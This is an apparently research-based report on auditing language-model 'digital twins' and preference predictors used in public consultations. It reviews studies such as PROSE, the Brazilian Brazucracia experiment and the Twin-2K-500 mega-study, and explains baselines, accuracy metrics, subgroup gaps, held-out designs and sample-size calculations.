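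GPT-4o may misread certain people however the prompt is worded, or these four people may have written comments that reveal so little about their votes that any model would have difficulty predicting those votes. Four people are too few to tell which explanation is right. Either way, the grader would miss many of the errors it is supposed to catch. When PROSE's prompts were wrong about someone, the grading prompt was also wrong in half the cases. Disagreements between them were little help in identifying which was wrong, since each was right in four of the eight.

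The grades for the slates therefore call for some caution. PROSE's average grades ranged from 3.39 to 3.87 on the four datasets. A 3 means the statement captures a majority of the details of the person's opinion, and a 4 means it captures around two-thirds. PROSE scored higher than four simpler methods on every dataset, although 2 of the 16 differences were small enough to be due to chance. The comparison was unfair to PROSE in one respect, because the researchers used the grader's own scores to match people to statements for two of the simpler methods but not for PROSE. Doing the same for PROSE would typically have raised its average by about 15%.

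In one of the simpler methods, the researchers gave GPT-4o only the topic and the word limit and had it write a representative slate without seeing anybody's opinions. For reviews of an obesity drug, this slate scored 3.15. That was below PROSE's 3.39 but, oddly, above the 2.75 for a slate that GPT-4o wrote in one go after reading all the reviews. Perhaps GPT-4o had already learned what people tend to say about the drug. The GPT-4o grader may also give higher scores to the sort of statement GPT-4o writes when it has nothing specific to go on. Ratings from real reviewers, unlike more grades from GPT-4o, could have distinguished between these explanations.

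### Models trained on people's choices

PROSE and the two US pilots use general-purpose models with carefully written prompts. Other researchers have trained models on people's actual choices.

The Habermas Machine takes this approach. It grew out of a 2022 system by Bakker and colleagues, who trained reward models, which output a score instead of text, to capture individual participants' preferences between statements. Tessler and colleagues found that such training can matter more than a model's size. This finding helps a designer choose a predictor, but it doesn't show how often the better predictor is wrong, or whose preferences it gets wrong. To find out, an auditor would have to hide some participants' rankings from the predictor and score its predictions separately for different kinds of people.

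A Brazilian study did test for such differences. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) restates the study, which Gudiño-Rosero first published with Grandi and Hidalgo in 2024. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers used a website called Brazucracia to choose between pairs of policy proposals. The 67 proposals came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. The volunteers made 8,719 choices, about 33 each. The researchers fine-tuned six language models (trained them a little further) on the choices of a random half of the volunteers, then had the models predict the other half's choices.

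The models had much less information about each person than in the US pilots. The prompts described a person's political orientation and demographic characteristics, such as age, sex, education and location, but not their opinions on particular policies. LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from Meta, was right 76.7% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo was right 70.4% of the time. BERT, an older and simpler model included as a benchmark, scored 50.8%, about the same as guessing. The newer LLaMA-3 8B was no more accurate than LLaMA-2 7B, and all of these models are now obsolete.

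As a baseline, the researchers used a "bundle rule", which predicts that left-wing participants always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The language models did better than this rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. For example, when left-wing participants chose between a proposal in Lula's programme and one outside it, the rule was right 71% of the time and every language model was right at least 80% of the time.

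The bundle rule is a weak baseline because it ignores how popular each proposal is. If nearly everyone would rather curb tax evasion than privatise state companies, a model can learn this from the training half and predict it for everybody else. The models were right in 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, where the bundle rule cannot make a prediction, but popularity might explain part of that accuracy. A tougher baseline would always predict the proposal that won more often in the training half. Simple predictors can be hard to beat even with much richer data. Toubia (2025) found that digital twins, language models given detailed information about one real person and asked to answer as that person would, were no more accurate than personas based only on demographics.

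All six models were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives and centrists, and for people with a college education than for people without one. The researchers retrained the models on equal numbers from each group before comparing them, so the over-representation of liberals among the volunteers doesn't explain the gap. If an organiser used such a model, conservatives without a college education would probably get the least accurate predictions.

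Gudiño-Rosero reports a margin of error for LLaMA-2 of 0.0014, or about 0.14 percentage points, which is too small to take at face value. The people in the test half made roughly 4,360 choices. Even if these were all independent, the usual 95% margin would be about 1.3 percentage points, roughly nine times as large. The smaller figure may describe the average over repeated resampling of the same volunteers. It is not a sound estimate of the model's likely error on other Brazilians.

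The researchers also tested whether predictions could improve an estimate of the whole group's preferences. They gave each proposal a win rate, the share of its pairings that it won:

W<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>ij</sub> / Σ<sub>j</sub> (w<sub>ij</sub> + w<sub>ji</sub>)

The researchers calculated each proposal's win rate from how often participants chose it over other proposals. The win rates from a random 5% of the volunteers, about 13 people, explained about 30% of the variation in the full group's win rates. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised this to about 75%. For a 25% sample, the gain was only 7 to 10 percentage points.

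This could help an organiser who has heard from very few people and wants an overall ranking of proposals. But an overall ranking can be right even when many individual predictions are wrong, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The algorithm that selects a slate assigns particular people to particular statements, so it benefits much less from errors cancelling out.

### Predictions about groups

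*The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework*, from the Collective Intelligence Project, proposes a test that doesn't involve individuals. The test uses real answers from Global Dialogues, the organisation's surveys on AI. Six rounds of the surveys reached more than 10,000 people in 2025, according to *Democracy and AI*, the organisation's review of that year.

The tester picks a demographic group, such as urban American women aged 18 to 25, and gives a model the group's real answers to some of the questions. The model then predicts what percentage of the group chose each answer to another question. For instance, the tester might tell the model that 70% of the group find emotional bonds with pets completely acceptable, and ask it to predict the group's views on emotional bonds with chatbots. The tester then compares the predicted percentages with the real ones. The framework also covers whether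 a model adjusts its predictions when given new information about a group, and whether it is equally accurate for different populations.

The result depends on how the tester measures the distance between two sets of percentages. Suppose that 50% of a group find something acceptable, 30% are neutral and 20% find it unacceptable. One model predicts 40%, 40% and 20%, and another predicts 40%, 30% and 30%. Both misplace 10% of the group, but the first counts those supporters as neutral, while the second makes the more serious error of counting them as opponents. A measure that ignores the order of the options would score both models the same.

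Good predictions about groups are also not enough for choosing a slate, because the choice depends on whether the same people approve of different statements. Suppose 50 of 100 people approve of statement A and 50 approve of statement B. A slate with both statements has something for everyone if these are different people, but nothing for the other 50 if they are the same people. Predicting both percentages perfectly would not distinguish the two cases.

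In its announcement, the organisation described the framework as a pilot and promised a leaderboard of models. By the 2025 review, the framework was running on Weval, the organisation's platform for evaluating AI models, and the organisation planned to extend it to more regions and to AI agents in 2026. Neither document contains scores, so readers can judge the design of the test but not the models.

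### Who ran the tests and what others could repeat

None of the published results described here came from an outsider. Fish and Procaccia helped build and test both generative social choice systems, and OpenAI let the PROSE researchers use its models for free. The teams behind the Polis experiment and the Habermas Machine comparison included the systems' developers. The study in Brazil compared other people's language models, but Hidalgo had introduced the idea of "augmented democracy" that it explores.

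The builders published details that allow others to criticise their work, including the overlap between the two sets of errors in the PROSE test. But none of these studies is a full third-party audit. The builders chose the people, statements and baselines themselves, and an independent auditor might have chosen harder ones.

The Collective Intelligence Project comes closer to being a third party because it doesn't develop the models it tests. However, its review of 2025 lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI among its partners and Google.org among its funders. It also has some stake in whether digital twins work, because it wants them to represent people's interests when AI agents act on people's behalf.

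Outsiders could repeat much of this work today. Fish and colleagues published the responses from the chatbot pilot, a consultation part-funded by an AI company, so others can retest it. Boehmer and colleagues published their code, and the Bowling Green votes and the Brazilian choices are public too. In its *Global Dialogues Challenge*, the Collective Intelligence Project promises that its survey data will always be open for anyone to build on. With these data, an auditor could test a current model, add tougher baselines and compare accuracy between groups without an organiser's cooperation.

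Newer models may have seen public data during training. The chatbot responses have been online since 2023, and a model that has memorised them would look better at predicting people than it is. New answers would avoid this problem, and Global Dialogues, which Agnew describes as running every two months, could supply them with each round. An auditor would still have to collect the original participants' ratings of the winning statements, because neither the chatbot pilot nor the PROSE experiments include them.

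## What large studies of simulated individuals show about accuracy

The tests on consultations covered a few hundred people at most. Researchers in marketing, psychology and economics have run much larger tests, mostly on digital twins. Reported accuracy ranges from very good to very poor, and much of the difference comes from how the researchers score the predictions.

### The Columbia mega-study

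Several of these tests use Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Toubia and colleagues released in 2025. It contains the answers of 2,058 US adults to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. The team gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini each person's record, without the answers it had to predict, and its predictions were 71.7% accurate. When people answered the same questions again, they matched their earlier answers with an accuracy of about 82%. The model was therefore 88% as accurate as people repeating their own answers, which seems close to the best that any prediction could do.

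Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, tested digital twins of the same people on new questions. They ran 19 studies on topics from privacy to hiring algorithms, all preregistered, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data. GPT-4.1 predicted each person's answers on 164 outcomes from their full record of about 128,000 characters.

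The average accuracy was 0.748, on a measure that gives 0.75 to a prediction that misses by a quarter of the scale. Test-retest agreement was 0.817, although that figure came from different questions. Random answers scored 0.629, well above zero, because two points picked at random on a scale are on average a third of its length apart.

The twins' accuracy was 63% of the way from that of random answers to test-retest agreement. But Toubia reported that GPT-4.1 was about as accurate with only 14 demographic facts about each person as with the full record. The remaining difference could easily be chance.

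The full record did improve the correlation between predictions and answers, which measures whether people with higher predictions also gave higher answers. The correlation averaged 0.197, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is low, but it was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that must be trained on real answers to the question it predicts, needed answers from about 180 people to do as well as the twins. With 650 people, its correlation was still below 0.29. Peng and colleagues doubt that data of this kind can support correlations much above 0.3.

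The twins' answers also varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their average answer was off by a mean of 0.35 standard deviations, which the researchers estimate makes it about as informative as asking ten people.

Correlations were especially low for the 12 political outcomes, and also lower for questions where one answer was more socially acceptable. The twins tended to trust technology more than the people they represented did, finding online targeting less intrusive and accepting algorithmic hiring more readily. In a consultation about how chatbots use personal data, errors like these would favour permissive statements. Correlations for questions about technology were relatively high, so an auditor who looked only at correlation would miss this bias.

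### Four scores for the same predictions

Peng and colleagues scored the predictions for each outcome in four ways:

- Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between prediction and answer, as a share of the scale's length.
- Correlation shows how well the predictions track differences between people on that question.
- The difference of means is the distance between the average prediction and the average answer, in standard deviations of the real answers.
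- The ratio of spreads is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the real answers.

These scores can point in opposite directions. Suppose five people rate a statement about deleting chat logs from 0 to 4, and three models predict their ratings:

| | Real rating | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Carla | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
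| Dev | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Ewa | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| **Accuracy** | | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| **Correlation** | | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| **Difference of means** | | 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| **Ratio of spreads** | | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Model A predicts a 2 for everyone. It has the highest accuracy, although its predictions don't distinguish between participants. (Its correlation is undefined because its predictions never vary, but Peng and colleagues count such cases as 0.) Model B ranks the participants correctly but predicts a rating one level too high for each of them, and it has the lowest accuracy. Model C's predictions have the same mean and spread as the actual ratings but are matched to the wrong people. It is more accurate than Model B, yet it predicts that the statement's strongest supporter will be its strongest critic.

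Model B would be the best of the three for choosing a slate if it overrated every statement by the same amount. If it overrated only this statement, the difference of means would reveal the problem, but correlation would not.

A milder case occurred in the mega-study. For an outcome about feeling a lack of control, giving GPT-4.1 the full record instead of demographics alone raised its correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, so it became much better at telling people apart. Its accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

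An auditor also has to check which correlation an organiser reports. A correlation across people compares different participants' answers to the same question, while a correlation across questions compares one participant's answers to different questions. High correlations across questions are much easier to achieve, because almost everyone rates some statements higher than others. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) tested newer models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, on Twin-2K-500. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, so even the best model hardly improved on GPT-4.1-mini. Most correlations across people were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks they were no better than chance. The correlations across questions were medium to large.

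Matching an average is equally weak evidence of accuracy about individuals. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-4.1-mini's predictions for 12 of the experiments in Twin-2K-500. One experiment tested whether the framing of a choice changes what people choose. The framing shifted people's choices by 0.76 standard deviations and their digital twins' choices by 0.94, which is a fair match. But among people who saw the same version, the correlation between predictions and answers was 0.003. The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028.

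Most of these experiments had little to do with the personal information in the record, so Wang and colleagues added a test that should have been easier. Six models, including GPT-5.4, predicted how Democrats and Republicans see each other. Newer models and richer information improved some results, but they did not reliably reduce the number of answers a researcher would need from real people.

### Two-hour interviews

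The best evidence for digital twins comes from a project that collected much more personal material. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI voice interviewer talk to 1,052 US adults about their lives and views for about two hours each. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes, twice, two weeks apart. In the project's first version, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, the twins predicted the participants' first answers 85% as accurately as the participants' own second answers did.

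The current version uses Anthropic's much newer Claude Opus 5.5. A prediction counts as correct only if it exactly matches the participant's choice. Opus 5.5 was right 72.8% of the time when given the participant's interview and answers to other survey questions. Participants matched their own earlier answers 79.5% of the time, so relative accuracy is now 92%, or 87% with the interview alone.

With demographics alone, Opus 5.5 scored 60.4%, barely better than the 59.3% it would have scored by always predicting the most common answer. Adding personal detail raised accuracy a good deal here, unlike in the mega-study.

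Park and colleagues also checked whether the twins resembled the person or just a typical respondent. A twin given only demographics agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with a generic twin, which had no personal information, 75% of the time. A twin given the interview and survey answers agreed with the real person 73% of the time and with the generic twin 64% of the time.

The twins' answers still varied less than people's, with 87% of the spread, up from 70% with demographics alone. In games played for real money, Opus 5.5 did no better than predicting the average choice, however much it knew about the player. A conventional model that learned from other participants' answers reached 72.6% on the survey without using the interviews. However, that model needs real answers to the question it predicts, which an organiser does not have for a newly written statement.

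### Knowing the question and knowing the person

Much of a model's accuracy can come from predicting how people in general answer a question. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compared models with a baseline that predicts each person's answer as the average of the other participants' answers. The baseline was more accurate in all four datasets, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. The models were GPT-4.1 in the mega-study, GPT-4.1-mini in Twin-2K-500, GPT-3 in a US election survey, and a version of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on social science experiments.

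The next table compares their result for Twin-2K-500 with two of Park and colleagues' results. The last column shows the model's improvement over the baseline as a fraction of the gap between the baseline and test-retest agreement, or (model − baseline) / (test-retest − baseline).

| | Baseline | Model | Test-retest | Relative accuracy | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, demographics only | 59.3 | 60.4 | 79.5 | 76% | 5% |
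| Opus 5.5, interview and survey | 59.3 | 72.8 | 79.5 | 92% | 67% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, Twin-2K-500 record | 75.6 | 72.7 | 81.6 | 89% | less than 0 |

The baseline is the most common answer in the first two rows and the average answer in the third, and the two projects measured accuracy differently, but the contrast between their results is still large. The interview-based twins covered two-thirds of the distance, while the Twin-2K-500 twins fell short of the baseline. Relative accuracy doesn't show this difference because it is almost the same in the last two rows, so an auditor should ask for the figures in the last column.

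An organiser cannot use the average answer to a new statement in place of a model, because the average is unknown until people have rated the statement. The organiser might therefore call the comparison with the average unfair, but an auditor who has collected real ratings knows the average and needs it to test whether the model captures anything about individuals.

Shuffling predictions between participants is another easy check, and it needs no baseline. Ahn and colleagues reassigned each participant's predictions to someone else in the same study, and repeated this 10,000 times. In the mega-study, GPT-4.1's original predictions explained 4.4% of the variation around each question's average, while the shuffled ones never explained more than 0.04%. The original predictions therefore contained a small but real amount of information about individuals. If an organiser's preferred score hardly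 changes under this shuffle, it is not measuring that information.

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed about 2,900 Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 chose between the same stories. Its choice matched a given person's 66% of the time, or 68% if it reasoned first, while another participant's choice matched 61% of the time. People who saw the same pair again four weeks later repeated their own choice 74% of the time.

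Even without any information about the people whose choices it was predicting, GPT-5.4 could beat another participant because it usually picked the life that most people prefer, whereas any one participant has personal tastes and sometimes answers somewhat randomly. The researchers estimate that it identified the majority's preference for 86% to 92% of the pairs, and that about a fifth of people truly preferred the other life. Adding a person's demographics and answers to eight questions about their attitudes made no meaningful difference. Abdel Haq and colleagues say they cannot establish that the model predicts specific individuals' choices. Their result supports using a model to draft popular statements more than it supports using one to decide who would reject them.

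A fair baseline for a model that knows only demographics is a table of how people with the same demographics usually answer. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compares Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models with such tables, built from real survey data. On ten questions about US attitudes, Sonnet 4.6 at best matched the table's accuracy of 58.9%, while logistic regression, a standard statistical method, reached 62.2%. On questions about values in 63 countries, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than the table.

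### How much of this applies to consultations

The mega-study may understate how accurately a model can predict preferences in a consultation. Participants in a consultation write about the topic at hand, while most of the long records in Twin-2K-500 cover other things, such as personality and reasoning.

Ahn and colleagues used data from Twin-2K-500, in which people answered some questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation around each question's average was stable, and no model could have predicted the rest. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, and only a tenth was a general tendency to give high or low answers. GPT-4.1-mini recovered about a tenth of the question-specific part overall, but roughly a quarter on ten questions about support for policies and less than 1% on 29 questions about other things.

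The records include political party and ideology, which probably helped with the policy questions. The result is hard to reconcile with the mega-study's low correlations on politics, though the questions and models differed. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a model that predicts views accurately on one political topic will do so on another.

Newer models also predict this kind of data poorly. In the mega-study, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and two other models explained between 2.2% and 3.4% of the variation around the average, less than GPT-4.1's 4.4%. Having relevant information seems to matter more than the choice of model.

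The amount of text a person provides may affect accuracy less than expected. When Park and colleagues removed a random 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. That still left about 1,300 words per person, more than many people would write in a consultation.

A model given very little information about a person may rely on surface similarity. *LLMs as survey respondents* (Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl, 2026) tested Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small on filling in people's missing answers to two surveys about vehicles. The baseline turned every possible answer into a sentence and picked the one closest in meaning to something the person had already said. In a survey on light electric vehicles, none of the three models clearly beat this baseline when given only about four of a person's 21 answers. When given half, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna did. All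 three models beat it in the other survey, on automated vehicles, but those data are public and may have been in the models' training data.

This baseline would suit consultations well. A participant who writes "companies should delete my data" will probably like a statement that uses nearly the same words, and a model can predict that without understanding the participant's priorities. A model that does no better than text matching would fail on the statements that need judgement, such as one that trades deletion against a better service.

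The abortion pilot suggests that relevant opinions do help. If ratings follow a normal distribution, predictions that have a correlation of r with them put two people in the right order with a probability of 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. The mega-study's average correlation of 0.197 corresponds to 56%, far below GPT-4o's 83.3% in the pilot. The figures are only roughly comparable, and abortion is a divisive topic, but the gap is too large to dismiss for those reasons.

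### Predictions about groups

Some organisers may want only the views of a group, which are easier to predict in principle. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) tests such predictions on 20 datasets from around the world. Like the Digital Twin Evaluation Framework, it has a model predict what share of a group chose each answer. A perfect prediction scores 100, and a prediction that splits people equally between the options scores 0. The best of 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. On a yes-or-no question where 70% of people say yes, a score of 40 would mean predicting that 58% do. Ten models scored below 0. All of these models are now old, and larger ones did better, so current models may well score higher.

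SimBench found that training models to follow instructions, as developers do with most models, improved predictions on questions where people largely agreed but worsened them where people were most divided. For yes-or-no questions, the training stopped helping once opinion was split more evenly than about 76 to 24. This matters for consultations, which tend to be about questions more divisive than that.

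The survey company Verasight published a more recent test on June 2, 2026. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) used GPT-5.4 to simulate 1,000 US adults, whose profiles they assembled from census records and estimated political attitudes. They compared the results with real surveys on 16 questions and found an average error of 6.6 percentage points. The error was 1.8 points for voting intentions in congressional elections but 12.8 points for awareness of recent events in Venezuela. Simulating 5,000 people instead of 500 made almost no difference.

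Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simulated respondents cannot replace them. But it reported the results that favoured simulation, and it used a good benchmark. It repeatedly drew samples of 1,000 real respondents from its own data to measure how far an ordinary poll would miss by chance. The simulation's errors were close to that level on the two best-known questions and much larger on most others. The larger errors are more relevant to consultations, which usually ask about things nobody has polled before.

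### Who gets the worst predictions

The mega-study's digital twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. The Brazilian study found a similar education gap using different models. In a consultation, predictions could therefore be least accurate for the people organisers already find hardest to reach.

Richer information about people may narrow the gaps in accuracy between groups. In Park and colleagues' survey test, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups was 7.9 points when Opus 5.5 was given only demographics, and 5.2 points when it was given interviews and survey answers. The gap by education fell from 6.9 to 2.7 points. Only the gap by religious attendance grew, from 2.7 to 3.9 points.

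Interpreting such gaps in accuracy requires test-retest agreement for each group. Participants' own consistency also differed by 5.2 points between political groups, so the remaining gap may only mean that some groups answer less consistently. If a group's answers are as stable as everyone else's and the model still predicts them badly, the error comes from the model.

Models may also be less accurate for people with unusual views, whatever their demographics. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 and three open models fill in a personality questionnaire based on people's Facebook posts. These models are old, and the posts did not consistently improve the predictions. The models did best for people who scored near the middle on each trait and often gave middling answers for people at the extremes. In a consultation, the people at the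 extremes include a statement's strongest supporters, whom the algorithm has to find.

Models can also exaggerate how far a group's members think alike. Chen and colleagues found that political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. A consultation that relied on such predictions might show conservatives and liberals each united behind a different statement when both groups are divided in much the same way. In Verasight's test, GPT-5.4 made the opposite error and made Democrats and Republicans too similar. The average error was 13.8 points for Democrats and 11.7 for Republicans, about twice the overall figure, because errors in opposite directions partly cancelled out when the groups were combined. An auditor cannot predict which of these errors a system will make, so the auditor has to measure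 it.

Predictions with a realistic spread can still have these problems. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that Peng and colleagues had fine-tuned on participants' earlier answers. In the mega-study, fine-tuning raised the spread of the model's predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but the model recovered less than half as much of what was specific to each person and question.

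### What an accuracy report should contain

At a minimum, a report should name the exact model and prompt. It should compare the model's error with that of a simple baseline and with the error people make when repeating their own answers. It should also give the correlation across people or the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, along with the average prediction, the average rating, and the ratio of their spreads. It should repeat these figures for each group, with margins of error.

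Here is part of such a report for an invented consultation with ratings from 0 to 4. The average predictions match the average ratings, so the table leaves them out.

| | Everyone | People over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the baseline (each statement's average rating) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average error of the model | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Average difference when people rate again | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Pairs of people in the right order | 70% | 54% |
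| Ratio of spreads | 0.8 | 0.5 |

For participants as a whole, the model's accuracy is halfway between the baseline and test-retest agreement, which is respectable. For people over 65, the model does worse than giving everyone the average rating, and it ranks them only slightly better than chance. Their own ratings are as stable as anyone else's, so inconsistent answers don't explain the poor predictions. Without the table, the organiser could truthfully advertise predictions "94% as accurate as people's own answers", and the figure would still be 85% for people over 65.

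## How to draw a held-out sample and how large it must be

A model's measured accuracy depends on which answers the auditor hid from it and how many people gave them. A poor choice of either can make a weak model look good, even if the auditor reports every figure correctly.

### What to hide from the model

Suppose 200 people have each rated 30 statements. An auditor could hide any of the following:

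| What the auditor hides | What the system can still use | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| A few of each person's ratings | Their other ratings, and other people's ratings of the same statements | Filling gaps in a finished survey |
| Every rating of some statements | Everyone's ratings of the other statements | Predicting reactions to a new statement |
| Every rating by some people | Other people's ratings, and what these people wrote | Predicting for new participants |
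| Every rating on one topic | Ratings on other topics | Predicting in a new consultation |

Choosing a slate is closest to the second row, because nobody has rated a statement the model has just written. If the auditor hides only scattered ratings, the system may learn from other people's ratings how popular a statement is, which it couldn't do in real use. The chatbot pilot hid one rating at a time but avoided this problem because the prompt contained nobody else's ratings.

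*SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the second kind on film ratings. GPT-4.1-mini imitated 500 users of the MovieLens website, using their ratings of 250 films to predict their ratings of another 250. The correlation with the real ratings averaged 0.349. Adding each user's ratings of the other test films to the prompt raised it to 0.406. A correction raised it to 0.516 by learning from the model's own predictions how ratings of different films are related, then applying that pattern to the users' real ratings. None of these methods used a human rating of the film being predicted. An organiser could apply the same correction to a new statement, in which case the auditor should test both the raw and the corrected predictions.

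Withholding all of a person's answers matters most when the organiser has trained a model on participants' answers, as in the Brazilian study. Even then, a model that predicts new people's answers well may still do badly on new questions. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how the developers of Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, tested it both on new participants and on new experiments. In the test on new participants, the model had already learned how other people behaved in the same experiment.

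An auditor who wants to generalise to new statements also needs to sample enough statements. Suppose the model's average error varies between statements with a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100. With six statements, the estimate of its typical error has a standard error of 10/√6, or 4.1 points, however many people rate them. Reaching a 95% margin of error of 3 points takes about 43 statements. This sampling error doesn't arise if the auditor only wants to know about the five statements on the slate and tests all five. Testing the slate is also the better check of the published result, because the selection effect makes winning statements look more popular than they are.

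### Test questions the model has already seen

A model's score can overstate its accuracy if its training data included the test statements or their answers, yet researchers rarely rule this out. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with people, and only one of those studies tested the models on new scenarios.

The simplest way to avoid testing a model on statements it saw in training is to write new ones after its training data ends. However, a new statement about deleting personal data may closely resemble hundreds of old poll questions. It is safer to collect new answers too. The organiser fixes the model version, prompt and settings and hands over the predictions before the auditor asks people to respond, so the model cannot have memorised their answers.

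The auditor should also keep the test statements secret until it is time to make the predictions, because an organiser who knows them can try 20 prompts and submit the one that scores best. Running the statements through a hosted model reveals them to its provider, so the auditor should not count on using them again.

An auditor could search a model's training data for the test questions if the data were public, but developers of the most capable models usually publish only a cut-off date. Hullman and colleagues describe an alternative, which is to define a complete list of scenarios and draw the test cases from it at random. In a consultation, the list could be every statement the model drafted. The organiser could use a random part of the list to choose a prompt, and the auditor could use the rest to measure accuracy. The result is valid even if the model has memorised some statements,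 because it applies only to that list.

### How many people to ask

For each person, the gap is the model's prediction minus the real answer. To estimate the average gap to within a margin m at 95% confidence, an auditor needs about this many people:

n = (1.96 × σ / m)²

Here σ is the standard deviation of the gaps. If σ is 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.03, or 3 points, then n = (1.96 × 0.45 / 0.03)² ≈ 864.4, so the auditor needs 865 people.

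A standard deviation of 0.45 is realistic for yes-or-no votes, since an auditor would find roughly that if the model got one person in five wrong, equally often in each direction. Graded ratings can need far fewer people. In the abortion pilot, predictions missed by an average of 0.93 levels, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.19 on a 0 to 1 scale if the errors were roughly normal and centred on zero. With that standard deviation, about 160 people would be enough.

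The last column of the next table shows how large a simple random sample must be to include enough people from a group that makes up 5% of the population.

| Margin | People needed | Random sample needed for a 5% group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,945 | 38,900 |
| 3 points | 865 | 17,300 |
| 5 points | 312 | 6,240 |
| 10 points | 78 | 1,560 |

Few auditors could afford to survey 17,300 people, so they should oversample small groups. A sample of 1,730 people, with 865 from a small group and 865 from everyone else, gives a 3-point margin of error for each.

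The auditor must then weight the answers to get an overall figure. Suppose the model overstates approval by 10 points in the small group and is right on average for everyone else. The true overall gap is 0.5 points, but an unweighted average of this sample would give 5. Comparing the groups also takes more people than measuring each one, because both averages are uncertain. Estimating the difference between their gaps to within 3 points would take 1,729 people from each group.

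These figures assume a large population, but many consultations are small. If the auditor only wants to know about the 100 people who took part, a 3-point margin requires answers from 90 of them, so it makes sense to ask everyone. For the 2,031 people in the Bowling Green dataset, 607 would be enough for the same margin.

Showing that large errors occur below a given rate can take fewer answers. To show with 95% confidence that no more than 5% of predictions miss by more than one level, the auditor needs 59 randomly chosen predictions with no such miss, or 93 with only one.

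### Showing that an error is small

An audit can miss an error because it sampled too few people, so an auditor who wants to show that the error is small needs an equivalence test. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The auditor sets a limit in advance, based on how people will use the result, and concludes that the error is within that limit only if the whole 90% confidence interval falls within it.

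Here are two invented audits with a limit of 5 points in either direction and the same standard deviation of 0.45:

| | 50 people | 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 4.0 points | 2.5 points |
| 95% interval | −8.5 to 16.5 | 0.5 to 4.5 |
| 90% interval | −6.5 to 14.5 | 0.8 to 4.2 |
| Statistically significant error? | No | Yes |
| Error shown to be under 5 points? | No | Yes |

The larger audit found a real error and showed that it was tolerable. An organiser might prefer to publish the smaller audit because it found "no significant error", but that audit cannot rule out an overstatement of 16 points.

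Equivalence tests need larger samples than the formula above gives. If the limit is 3 points and the auditor asks 865 people, a model with no average error would pass only about 25% of the time. The auditor would need to ask about 1,930 people to give that model an 80% chance of passing, or about 3,130 for a model whose true average error is one point.

The limit needs a justification. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a limit of 5 points to test whether eight models performed alike, because the gap between them and better models was 30 to 48 points, and repeated the test with limits of 3 and 7. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), which is about labelling data, based its limit on how much human labellers differ from each other. In a consultation, the limit could be based on the decision. If the organiser treats statements within 5 points of each other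 as tied, errors below 2.5 points per statement cannot reverse the order of any two statements that aren't tied.

Passing the test overall is not enough. *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* warns that an average of zero can conceal subgroup effects that cancel out. High accuracy is not enough either. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but the 95% confidence intervals in an analysis based on its labels contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This can happen when errors are more common, or go in a different direction, for some groups of people than for others.

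Testing more groups makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor tests 20 groups at the usual 5% level and the model has no average error in any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, assuming the tests are independent. Testing each group at the 0.25% level brings this chance back to about 5%, but keeping the 3-point margin then requires 2,057 people per group instead of 865.

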